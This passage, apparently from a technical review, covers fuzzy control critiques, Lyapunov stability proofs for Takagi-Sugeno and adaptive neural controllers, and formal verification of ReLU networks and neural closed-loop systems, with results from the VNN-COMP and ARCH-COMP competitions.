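The two men also disagreed about whether fuzzy logic was necessary. Zadeh told Woehr that people cannot write precise rules for driving across an intersection, because they cannot say at what speed and distance they would brake. Kahan replied that sensors can measure whatever a driver perceives, and that he could design a vehicle to cross the intersection without using words like "very" and "somewhat". Zadeh was right that people find such thresholds hard to state, but an engineer can obtain them in other ways, for instance by measuring what drivers do.

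Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, attacked the logic itself in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993). In the standard version, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. In ordinary logic, "not both cold and dry" is equivalent to "humid, or neither cold nor humid", if "dry" means "not humid". But if a room is cold to degree 0.2 and humid to degree 0.4, the first description has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8 and the second has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. Elkan proved that if equivalent statements must always have equal degrees, at most two different degrees can exist, which rules out a graded scale.

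Defenders of fuzzy logic replied that it was never meant to preserve every equivalence of ordinary logic. That answers the theorem, but Elkan's explanation of why fuzzy controllers work is more relevant here. The controllers have few rules, they go from measurements to command in a single step, and engineers tune them until they perform well. Because there is no long chain of reasoning, inconsistencies in the logic don't build up. If Elkan was right, the success of these controllers is evidence that careful tuning and smooth interpolation work, but little evidence for fuzzy logic as a theory of reasoning.

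At the 1998 debate, Athans objected to fuzzy controllers' lack of a plant model and to their performance. He said conventional control would always do better on problems it could already solve. Zadeh did not contest the comparison. He called fuzzy control an addition to conventional control and wanted to discuss tasks such as driving, where the goal is hard to express as a number. He also accepted that a fuzzy solution might not work in every situation. In 1994 he had gone further, suggesting that soft computing might replace hard computing in control. Abramovitch recalled that supporters of fuzzy control had once proposed this replacement.

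Abramovitch thought that both men were right about the problems they had chosen. Conventional control engineers had shown little interest in washing machines. A washing machine has such simple dynamics that almost any sensible feedback improves it, so the lack of a stability proof hardly matters.

### One energy function for every blend

For plants with more difficult dynamics, fuzzy control had already begun to recover what it had given up. In 1985 Takagi and Sugeno proposed a fuzzy model of the plant in which each rule describes one region by a linear equation, "if the state is in region i, then x' = Aᵢx + Bᵢu". The vector x lists the state variables, u is the command, and the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ describe how the state and the command change x. Between regions, the model blends the equations with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

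The rod shows how such a model works. Its equation is θ'' = sin θ + u, and two rules reproduce it exactly for every angle up to 180 degrees:

- if the rod is near upright, then θ'' = θ + u
- if the rod is near hanging down, then θ'' = u

The first rule has the weight h = sin θ/θ, which is 1 when the rod is upright, 0.64 when it is horizontal and 0 when it hangs straight down. The second has the weight 1 − h. The blend is hθ + u, which equals sin θ + u.

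The earlier proof used the controller u = −2θ − 2ω and the Lyapunov function V = 1.5θ² + θω + 0.5ω². With the same controller, V would change at a rate of −θ² − ω² if only the first rule applied, and −2θ² − θω − ω² if only the second applied. Both rates are negative except when θ and ω are both zero. The rate for any blend of the rules is a weighted average of these two, so it is negative as well.

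*A New Fuzzy Lyapunov Approach to Non-Quadratic Stabilization of Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Models* (Abdelmalek, Goléa and Hadjili, 2007) credits the general theorem to Tanaka and Sugeno (1992). Aᵢ now stands for the closed loop under rule i, including the controller. If a single positive definite matrix P makes AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ negative definite for every i, then V = xᵀPx decreases under every blend, and the fuzzy system is stable. (A matrix M is positive definite if xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x, and negative definite if xᵀMx is negative for every nonzero x.) The proof works for any weights, however they change, because a weighted average of negative numbers is negative.

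The theorem covers only states that the model describes. For the rod, V must start below π², about 9.87, so that the angle can never reach 180 degrees. The proof then covers releases from rest at angles up to 147 degrees, compared with 162 degrees for the direct calculation.

It is not enough to check that the closed loop is stable under each rule separately. Consider these two matrices:

A₁ = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]]

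A₂ = [[−1, 0], [4, −1]]

A matrix's eigenvalues are the rates at which its system's basic motions grow or shrink. Both eigenvalues of each matrix equal −1, so each system is stable. Under A₁ the second variable feeds the first but soon dies away, and then the first does too. Under A₂ the roles are reversed. In the equal blend, [[−1, 2], [2, −1]], each variable feeds the other, and the eigenvalues are −3 and +1. If both variables start at 1, both grow like eᵗ and are about 20 times as large after three units of time. A single P that worked for both A₁ and A₂ would prove this unstable blend stable, so no such P can exist.

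Wang, Tanaka and Griffin (1996), in *An approach to fuzzy control of nonlinear systems*, turned the theorem into a design method. The engineer represents the plant by a Takagi-Sugeno model and gives each rule its own linear feedback, u = −Fᵢx. The controller blends these feedbacks using the model's weights. Where more than one rule is active, the feedback designed for one rule also acts on the plant equation of another, so the stability conditions have to cover pairs of rules.

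A computer can search for the feedback gains Fᵢ and the matrix P at the same time. Products of these unknowns would make the search hard, but rewriting the conditions in terms of X = P⁻¹ and Mᵢ = FᵢX removes the products. The conditions then become linear matrix inequalities, which standard convex optimisation methods can solve.

If the computer finds no P, the closed loop may still be stable. Abdelmalek and colleagues note that a common P becomes harder to find as the number of rules grows. They give each rule its own matrix Pᵢ and blend the energy functions. This can prove stability where no common P exists, but the changing weights add a term to V'. The engineer has to limit how fast the weights change, and checking that limit requires a new calculation for each starting state.

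A stability proof can also fail because the claim is too strong. A rod with a weak motor is stable only near upright, so it is impossible to prove stability for all angles. *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2023) therefore develops stability conditions for a region around the equilibrium. Researchers were still working to make these proofs less restrictive nearly four decades after Takagi and Sugeno's proposal.

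Fuzzy control regained the stability guarantee by bringing back a model of the plant. An engineer can calculate V' from Takagi and Sugeno's rules because they describe what the plant will do, but not from the operator's rules, which describe only what to do. Engineers can derive the plant model from equations or fit it to measurements. If they fit it, the theorem applies to the fitted model, and someone still has to show that the real plant is close enough to it. Conventional stability proofs carry the same condition.

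In the debate, Athans called the search for a Lyapunov function for such blended designs ad hoc at best, and said that most forms of gain scheduling would perform better. Gain scheduling is the conventional practice of designing a linear controller for each of several operating conditions, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude, and moving between these controllers as conditions change.

He had a point about originality, since a blend of linear controllers is very close to gain scheduling. But gain scheduling also has the problem shown by A₁ and A₂, because controllers that each work at their own operating point can fail in between. A common P removes that doubt for both kinds of controller. The two traditions also partly merged. In 2003, for example, Korba and colleagues designed a gain-scheduled controller from a Takagi-Sugeno model, with a Lyapunov proof of stability.

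### Networks that learn while they steer

Neural control recovered some guarantees in the 1990s by a different method. Frank Lewis and his co-authors designed the rule for updating the weights of a robot arm's neural network so that a Lyapunov function would decrease. The network learned while the arm was moving, and the stability proof covered this learning.

A plant with a single state variable shows the idea. Suppose that x' = f(x) + u, where x should be zero and the function f is unknown. The network estimates f(x) by the sum of ŵᵢφᵢ(x), where the φᵢ are the outputs of its fixed hidden units and the ŵᵢ are adjustable weights. Suppose also that some ideal weights wᵢ, which nobody knows, would reproduce f(x) up to a small error ε(x). The controller cancels the estimate and adds ordinary feedback:

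u = −kx − Σŵᵢφᵢ(x)

The Lyapunov function measures the error in the state and the errors in the weights together:

V = x²/2 + Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²/(2γ)

Here γ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. The rate of change is

V' = −kx² + xε(x) + Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)(xφᵢ(x) − ŵᵢ'/γ)

The engineer cannot calculate the last sum because it contains the unknown ideal weights, but the rule ŵᵢ' = γxφᵢ(x) makes it zero whatever those weights are. That leaves V' = −kx² + xε(x), which is negative whenever |x| exceeds the largest approximation error divided by k. With an error of at most 0.1 and k = 5, V decreases whenever x is more than 0.02 from zero.

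Closer to zero, V can rise because the weights may drift. Lewis and his co-authors added a term that pulls the weights back, and proved that the tracking error and the weights both stay bounded. They also extended the method to networks that adjust their hidden units. In these networks the weights enter nonlinearly, and the proof needs further bounds. The result is weaker than asymptotic stability because the arm ends up near the desired path but not necessarily on it. In principle, stronger feedback brings the arm closer.

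This proof requires much less knowledge of the plant than the Takagi-Sugeno theorem, because f can remain unknown. The engineer still has to know the form of the equation, including how the command acts on the plant. For a robot arm, that form follows from mechanics, even if the engineer doesn't know the friction or the load.

The other premises are harder to check. A network can approximate f well only over a limited range of states, so the proof must also show that the state stays in that range. Rouhling found the same kind of circularity in the pendulum on a cart, and the remedy is to restrict the starting states. The basic theory also assumes that the controller can measure the whole state, that it adjusts the weights continuously and that the motors can deliver every command. In theory, a higher k reduces the error, but it demands more from the motors.

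The weights don't have to approach their ideal values either. The proof relies on the network continuing to learn, so the guarantee no longer applies if an engineer installs the network with fixed weights.

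## Can a trained network be checked for every possible input?

As with the heater network, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs as long as the weights no longer change. A computer may find the proof in seconds for a small control network, but the task becomes much harder as the network or the region of inputs grows.

### The search for a counterexample

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier must either find a counterexample, which is an input in the region that produces a forbidden output, or prove that none exists. For the heater network with the three faulty units, e = 5.5 is a counterexample.

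ReLUs let us do this search with algebra. A ReLU with input z is either active, with output z, or inactive, with output 0. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the problem becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique, can quickly solve such a list or show that it has no solution. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

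### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The founding case in this field was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The developers originally stored this advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

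Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Each of its five outputs is the score for one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that simulations could not rule out faults between the simulated cases. Verifiers of the time could handle only about 20 ReLUs in a single layer, so they built a new one and ran it on ten properties, including these:

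| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
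| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so if an aircraft is already turning, the network may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The specification was too strict, which became clear only from the counterexamples.

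Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. It gives every ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where they look for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. All variables start at zero. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which forces the output of the first ReLU up to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which also sets x to 0.5. The input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0, so the search ends with x = 0.5.

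On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs had failed to settle it. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others. Reluplex was also compared with general-purpose solvers on eight simple test problems, with a limit of four hours each. It solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and the solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

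### Why there is no fast method for every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and one that did would give fast algorithms for all the others.

3-SAT, another member of the family, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A network can express this problem if its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. With inputs a, b and c for the variables in the example clause, ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output adds up such terms for all clauses, so it is zero only when every clause is true.

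Inputs between 0 and 1 can also make this output zero, for example when every variable is one half. A second output rules these inputs out by adding up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) and the same expression for every other variable. Each term is zero when its variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so an input that makes both outputs zero solves the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

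This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems that Edoardo Manino built in a similar way from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved them all.

### Bounds instead of search

Most leading verifiers rely on bound propagation, which starts with limits on a network's inputs and works layer by layer to compute guaranteed limits on its outputs. If the output limits exclude every forbidden output, the property holds.

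Consider a controller with two ReLUs:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

For positive x only the second ReLU is active, and for negative x only the first, so u always equals −x. Suppose the specification requires the error u + x to stay between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from −1 to 1. The true error is always zero, but the verifier has to establish this from the weights.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. Both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so their outputs lie between 0 and 1. Their difference u lies between −1 and 1, and u + x lies between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but far too wide, because the calculation does not account for all the terms depending on the same x. The upper limit of 2 would require x to be −1 in one place and 1 in another.

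Linear relaxation keeps track of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, the upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope of one half:

z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

To find the largest possible u, the verifier uses the upper line for ReLU(−x), which it adds, and the lower line for ReLU(x), which it subtracts:

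u ≤ (1 − x)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 − x

The x cancels when the verifier adds it to u, so the error is at most 0.5. The same calculation with the lines exchanged gives a lower bound of −0.5. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines one layer at a time, from the output back to the input.

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. In this example, a slope of α gives an error of at most 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. This bound is smallest at a slope of 0.5 and twice as large at 0 or 1. In a large network, the best slope differs from one ReLU to the next. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, automatically adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to tighten the final bound.

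Even with the best slopes, the bounds of ±0.5 are too wide for the specification, so the verifier splits the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the input of the first ReLU is never positive and the input of the second is never negative, so the verifier can replace the ReLUs exactly by 0 and x. The error is then −x + x = 0. The other half works the same way. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for a region, splits the region if they are inconclusive, and repeats until it has decided every piece.

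A verifier that computes bounds only once can be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, but it may return "unknown". Branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one, can make the verifier complete for ReLU networks, so it always returns yes or no given enough time. The worst-case running time is still exponential, because each round of splitting can double the number of pieces.

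Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For networks with this many inputs, verifiers usually split on whether individual ReLUs are active or inactive instead. α,β-CROWN then includes the condition for each case in its linear bounds with an adjustable weight, the β in its name.

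The bounds for different pieces don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute many at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the number as tens of thousands in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They argue that traditional solvers scale poorly because those solvers make little use of such hardware. Linear relaxation also works for functions other than ReLUs, such as the sine in a pendulum's equation of motion.

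### Solvers and sets

Reluplex began a line of verifiers that treat the problem mainly as a logical search. Katz and his co-authors later developed its successor, Marabou. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from 3-SAT solvers. For example, if it tries making ReLUs 3, 8 and 20 active and reaches a contradiction that involves only 3 and 20, it records that these two cannot both be active and never explores that combination again. It detects contradictions by computing over-approximations of the network.

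Set-based verifiers instead follow the whole region through the network and compute the shape that comes out. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, represents regions as zonotopes, shapes that consist of a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. In the worked example it could write

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + s/4

ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + t/4

where s and t are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Then u = −x + (t − s)/4, and the error again lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

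NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, use star sets, which describe a region by linear inequalities. When a region lies on both sides of a ReLU's zero point, they can split it in two and pass each part on exactly. This gives the exact set of outputs, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. NNV therefore first tries random inputs to look for a counterexample, then a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and computes the exact set only if these fail.

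The three approaches now use many of one another's techniques. CORA also splits inputs and ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a conventional solver.

### How well the verifiers perform

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that seven tools completed that year's competition on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and the French tool PyRAT. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and the organisers presented its results in Lisbon in July.

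A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share. The main track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and these were the results of the leading tools:

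| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,150 | 59% |
| CORA | 1,056 | 53% |

Some of the figures are lower because the tool did not enter every benchmark. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

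SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It looks for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. Still, simple methods seem to find most of the faults, while proving that there are none takes much more work.

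Verifiers have improved since Reluplex. In these results, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark, including the cases Reluplex had left undecided. The benchmark uses the original ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT completed dozens of the proofs in under three seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for part of this progress.

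### Which networks are within reach?

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 on four benchmarks related to control and four with images:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights and constants | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Cersyve (safety conditions for control tasks) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a quadrotor) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 100% |
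| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (larger images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN solved all 338 control problems and 77% of the 618 image problems. But these percentages depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that simple bound propagation could already verify, so the tool would probably do better on a random sample. In a separate test on 60,000 image problems without such a filter, it ran out of time on 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For one of the six networks in that test, the figure was 14%.

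The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. One reason is that a stability condition has to hold over a wide range of states, in which many ReLUs can be either active or inactive. VGGNet16 is half a million times larger, but its properties concern small changes to a photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. With such small changes, most ReLUs stay in one state and need no splitting.

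The type of network also affects how hard it is to check. The vision transformers in the table have fewer weights than the CIFAR-100 networks, but they contain products and other nonlinear operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. However, the benchmark's proposers had excluded almost every image with a known counterexample, so the benchmark would hardly penalise a tool that wrongly declared everything true.

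Current verifiers can handle two kinds of problem. They can often check a network with up to about six inputs and thousands of weights, or sometimes a few hundred thousand, over a wide range of input values. They can also check a network with thousands of inputs and millions of weights if each input may change only slightly. For images, this usually means showing that tiny changes in brightness do not alter the label. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, lets each pixel value change by 1/255 of its full range. No benchmark in the table combines a large network with a wide range for thousands of inputs.

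### A single decision

All these proofs concern one pass from input to output. Reluplex proved that one ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Whether that turn prevents a collision also depends on how quickly the aircraft responds and what the intruder does. The turn changes the distance and angles that the system reads next, and the new values may lie outside the region the proof covers. The next decision may also come from a different network, because the system chooses among its 45 networks based on the previous advisory.

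The proof that the network outputs u = −x for every input x has the same limitation, because it does not cover the plant. This command brings x back to zero if the plant obeys x' = u, but not if it obeys x' = 2x + u.

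## Can the network and the machine it steers be verified together?

Reachability analysis extends a proof about a network to the closed loop of network and machine by following every possible motion forward in time. Researchers have used it to prove that small networks bring a model quadrotor to the right height and steer a model robot around an obstacle. Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds of operation, because small over-approximations at each step can accumulate until the result is too imprecise to be useful.

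### From one set of states to the next

The reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. A simulation follows one motion at a time, whereas reachability analysis follows the whole set. The controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command until the next reading. For each interval, the verifier goes through these steps:

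1. It starts with a set that certainly contains the current state.
2. It uses bound propagation to enclose every command the network could give in that set.
3. It pushes the states and commands through the plant's equations, to enclose every state the plant could pass through before the next reading.
4. It checks whether this enclosure touches the unsafe region.
5. It takes the states that are possible at the next reading as the new current set.

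If no enclosure touches the unsafe region before the time limit, the loop is safe for that period. If the task is to reach a goal, the final enclosure must lie entirely inside the goal.

An enclosure that touches the unsafe region proves nothing, because the plant may never reach the states in the overlap. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that the answer "unknown" carries no information. To show that a specification is false, a tool needs one real motion that violates it. CORA, the Munich tool, therefore simulates random runs first. If a run breaks the specification, CORA repeats it with guaranteed bounds, since ordinary simulations have errors.

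### Taylor models and zonotopes

The third step is difficult because the plant's equations are usually nonlinear and rarely have an exact solution. Many tools replace the equations with Taylor models, which are polynomials paired with intervals guaranteed to contain their error. In the pendulum's equation, for example, θ − θ³/6 can replace sin θ. For angles of up to 0.5 radians, the error is at most 0.5⁵/120, or about 0.0003. For angles of up to 3 radians, the same formula gives an error bound of about ±2, an interval twice as wide as the sine's whole range.

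Adding terms would solve this problem for the sine, but not for every function. Many networks use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), in place of the ReLU. If the range of x extends more than π on either side of zero, adding terms to the sigmoid's Taylor polynomial centred at zero eventually increases the error. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole range of x rather than around a single point. They compared the two methods on 1/(1 + 25x²), a standard hard case, for x between −1 and 1. With polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range of values, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. On some closed loops, this change alone produced a proof where the verifier had previously returned "unknown".

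The verifier also has to choose a shape for its sets. Boxes are the simplest, but they fit badly when a set turns. Suppose a plant rotates its two state variables by 45 degrees at every step and does nothing else. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box √2 times as wide. The next step turns that box, which then needs a wider one around it, so after ten steps the enclosure is 32 times too wide, although the true set has not grown. A zonotope stays exact because the verifier only rotates the directions that define it.

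Zonotopes also record which unknowns two quantities share, so that terms can cancel. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the unknowns and can therefore represent curved sets.

### How errors compound

The two-ReLU network from the previous section, which always outputs u = −x, shows why cancellation matters. Let it control a plant that changes from one reading to the next by

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.5uₖ

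Since uₖ equals −xₖ, every step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

Suppose the verifier tracks the ranges of x and u separately. If x lies between −r and r, so does u, and the verifier computes bounds of −1.5r and 1.5r for the next x. These bounds allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, which the network never produces. The computed range therefore grows by half at every step, even though the true range shrinks by half.

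Linear relaxation keeps the link between x and u. It gives u = −x + 0.5rs, where s is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The next state is then 0.5x + 0.25rs, which lies between −0.75r and 0.75r.

| Steps | True range | Separate ranges for x and u | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 | ±0.24 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 | ±0.06 |

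If the specification requires x to stay between −2 and 2, separate ranges fail to prove it at the second step. The loop never actually leaves its starting range, and linear relaxation proves the specification for any number of steps. The final range from linear relaxation is still about 58 times too wide, but that would matter only for a much stricter specification.

Splitting the starting range at zero removes this error, as it did for the network alone. In larger systems, however, the number of pieces quickly becomes the main computational burden.

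### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers for closed loops every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. For the 2026 category on neural control, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach comes from the Illinois team behind α,β-CROWN and combines its linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach, by researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The table shows some of the results for these two and CORA:

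| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| CartPole | 4 | 227 s, from a smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No proof | No proof | No proof |

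The fourth tool, immrax from Georgia Tech, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the verdict on one pendulum benchmark, so immrax's results are not directly comparable with those of the other tools.

The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 units and updates its commands every 0.1 seconds. It must bring the aircraft to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Each of the six starting values for position and velocity is uncertain by ±0.4. CROWN-Reach took about a hundred times as long as CORA because it split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach found a proof only when each of the six ranges was a hundredth as wide, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

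CartPole, a rod balanced on a moving cart, has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, or 500 steps. If each step overestimated the range of possible states by 1% and nothing offset the error, the range would end up about 145 times too wide. CORA's proof starts from ranges 40% as wide as the benchmark requires, or about 2.6% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the frequent control steps make verification difficult.

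In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying this to the limit's nonlinear formula, but the starting set may be just as important. At its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by less than 2% can already break the specification. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds, which leaves far more room there. CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", even though simulated runs look stable.

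One benchmark follows a collision-avoidance system through a whole series of advisories, which the ACAS Xu proofs did not do. The system, VerticalCAS, has nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, one for each possible previous advisory. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is already descending. It has to stay at least 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. These are the results of CORA and CROWN-Reach, which agreed in every case:

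| Rate of descent at the start | Pilot always chooses the middle response | Pilot always chooses the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | False |
| 25.5 feet per second | False | False |
| 28.5 feet per second | False | False |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. Analyzing the networks alone could not reveal this. At the two highest rates, the networks do not cause the failures. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder is less than 100 feet away two seconds later, even if the pilot pulls up from the first second with the strongest acceleration in the model. The proofs in the table also cover only two fixed ways of responding, whereas the benchmark covers every possible sequence of responses. A pilot who varied the response might receive different advisories.

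These networks are small compared with those that verifiers can check in isolation. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The verdicts changed little from the previous year, when five tools attempted the same benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main improvement in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

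### One analysis for the network and the plant

Most of these tools enclose the network by one method and the plant by another, and they can lose information when passing results between the two. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) put both into the form that network verifiers already use. Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear bounds, as a network verifier does with a ReLU. It then treats the whole run, with every copy of the network and every step of the plant, as one large network. CLIPPER can therefore bound the tenth state in terms of the starting state instead of a box around the ninth.

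This also makes branch and bound possible for the closed loop. CLIPPER can split neurons, as network verifiers do, or the range of a state variable at any point in the run. In tests on two benchmarks, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, with the same number of pieces.

Akinwande and his co-authors tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. They replaced the continuous motion of each plant with fixed time steps, which changed the problems slightly and made them easier to handle. By their count, CLIPPER solved ten and CORA eight, including problems with a false specification, where a tool only had to compute the reachable set. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER needed half a second for cruise control, compared with a minute for CORA, but CORA was three times faster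 on the harder navigation problem and 14 times faster on the easier one. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit badly when a vehicle turns, as in the rotation example. Neither tool could prove the quadrotor or the docking problem with fixed time steps.

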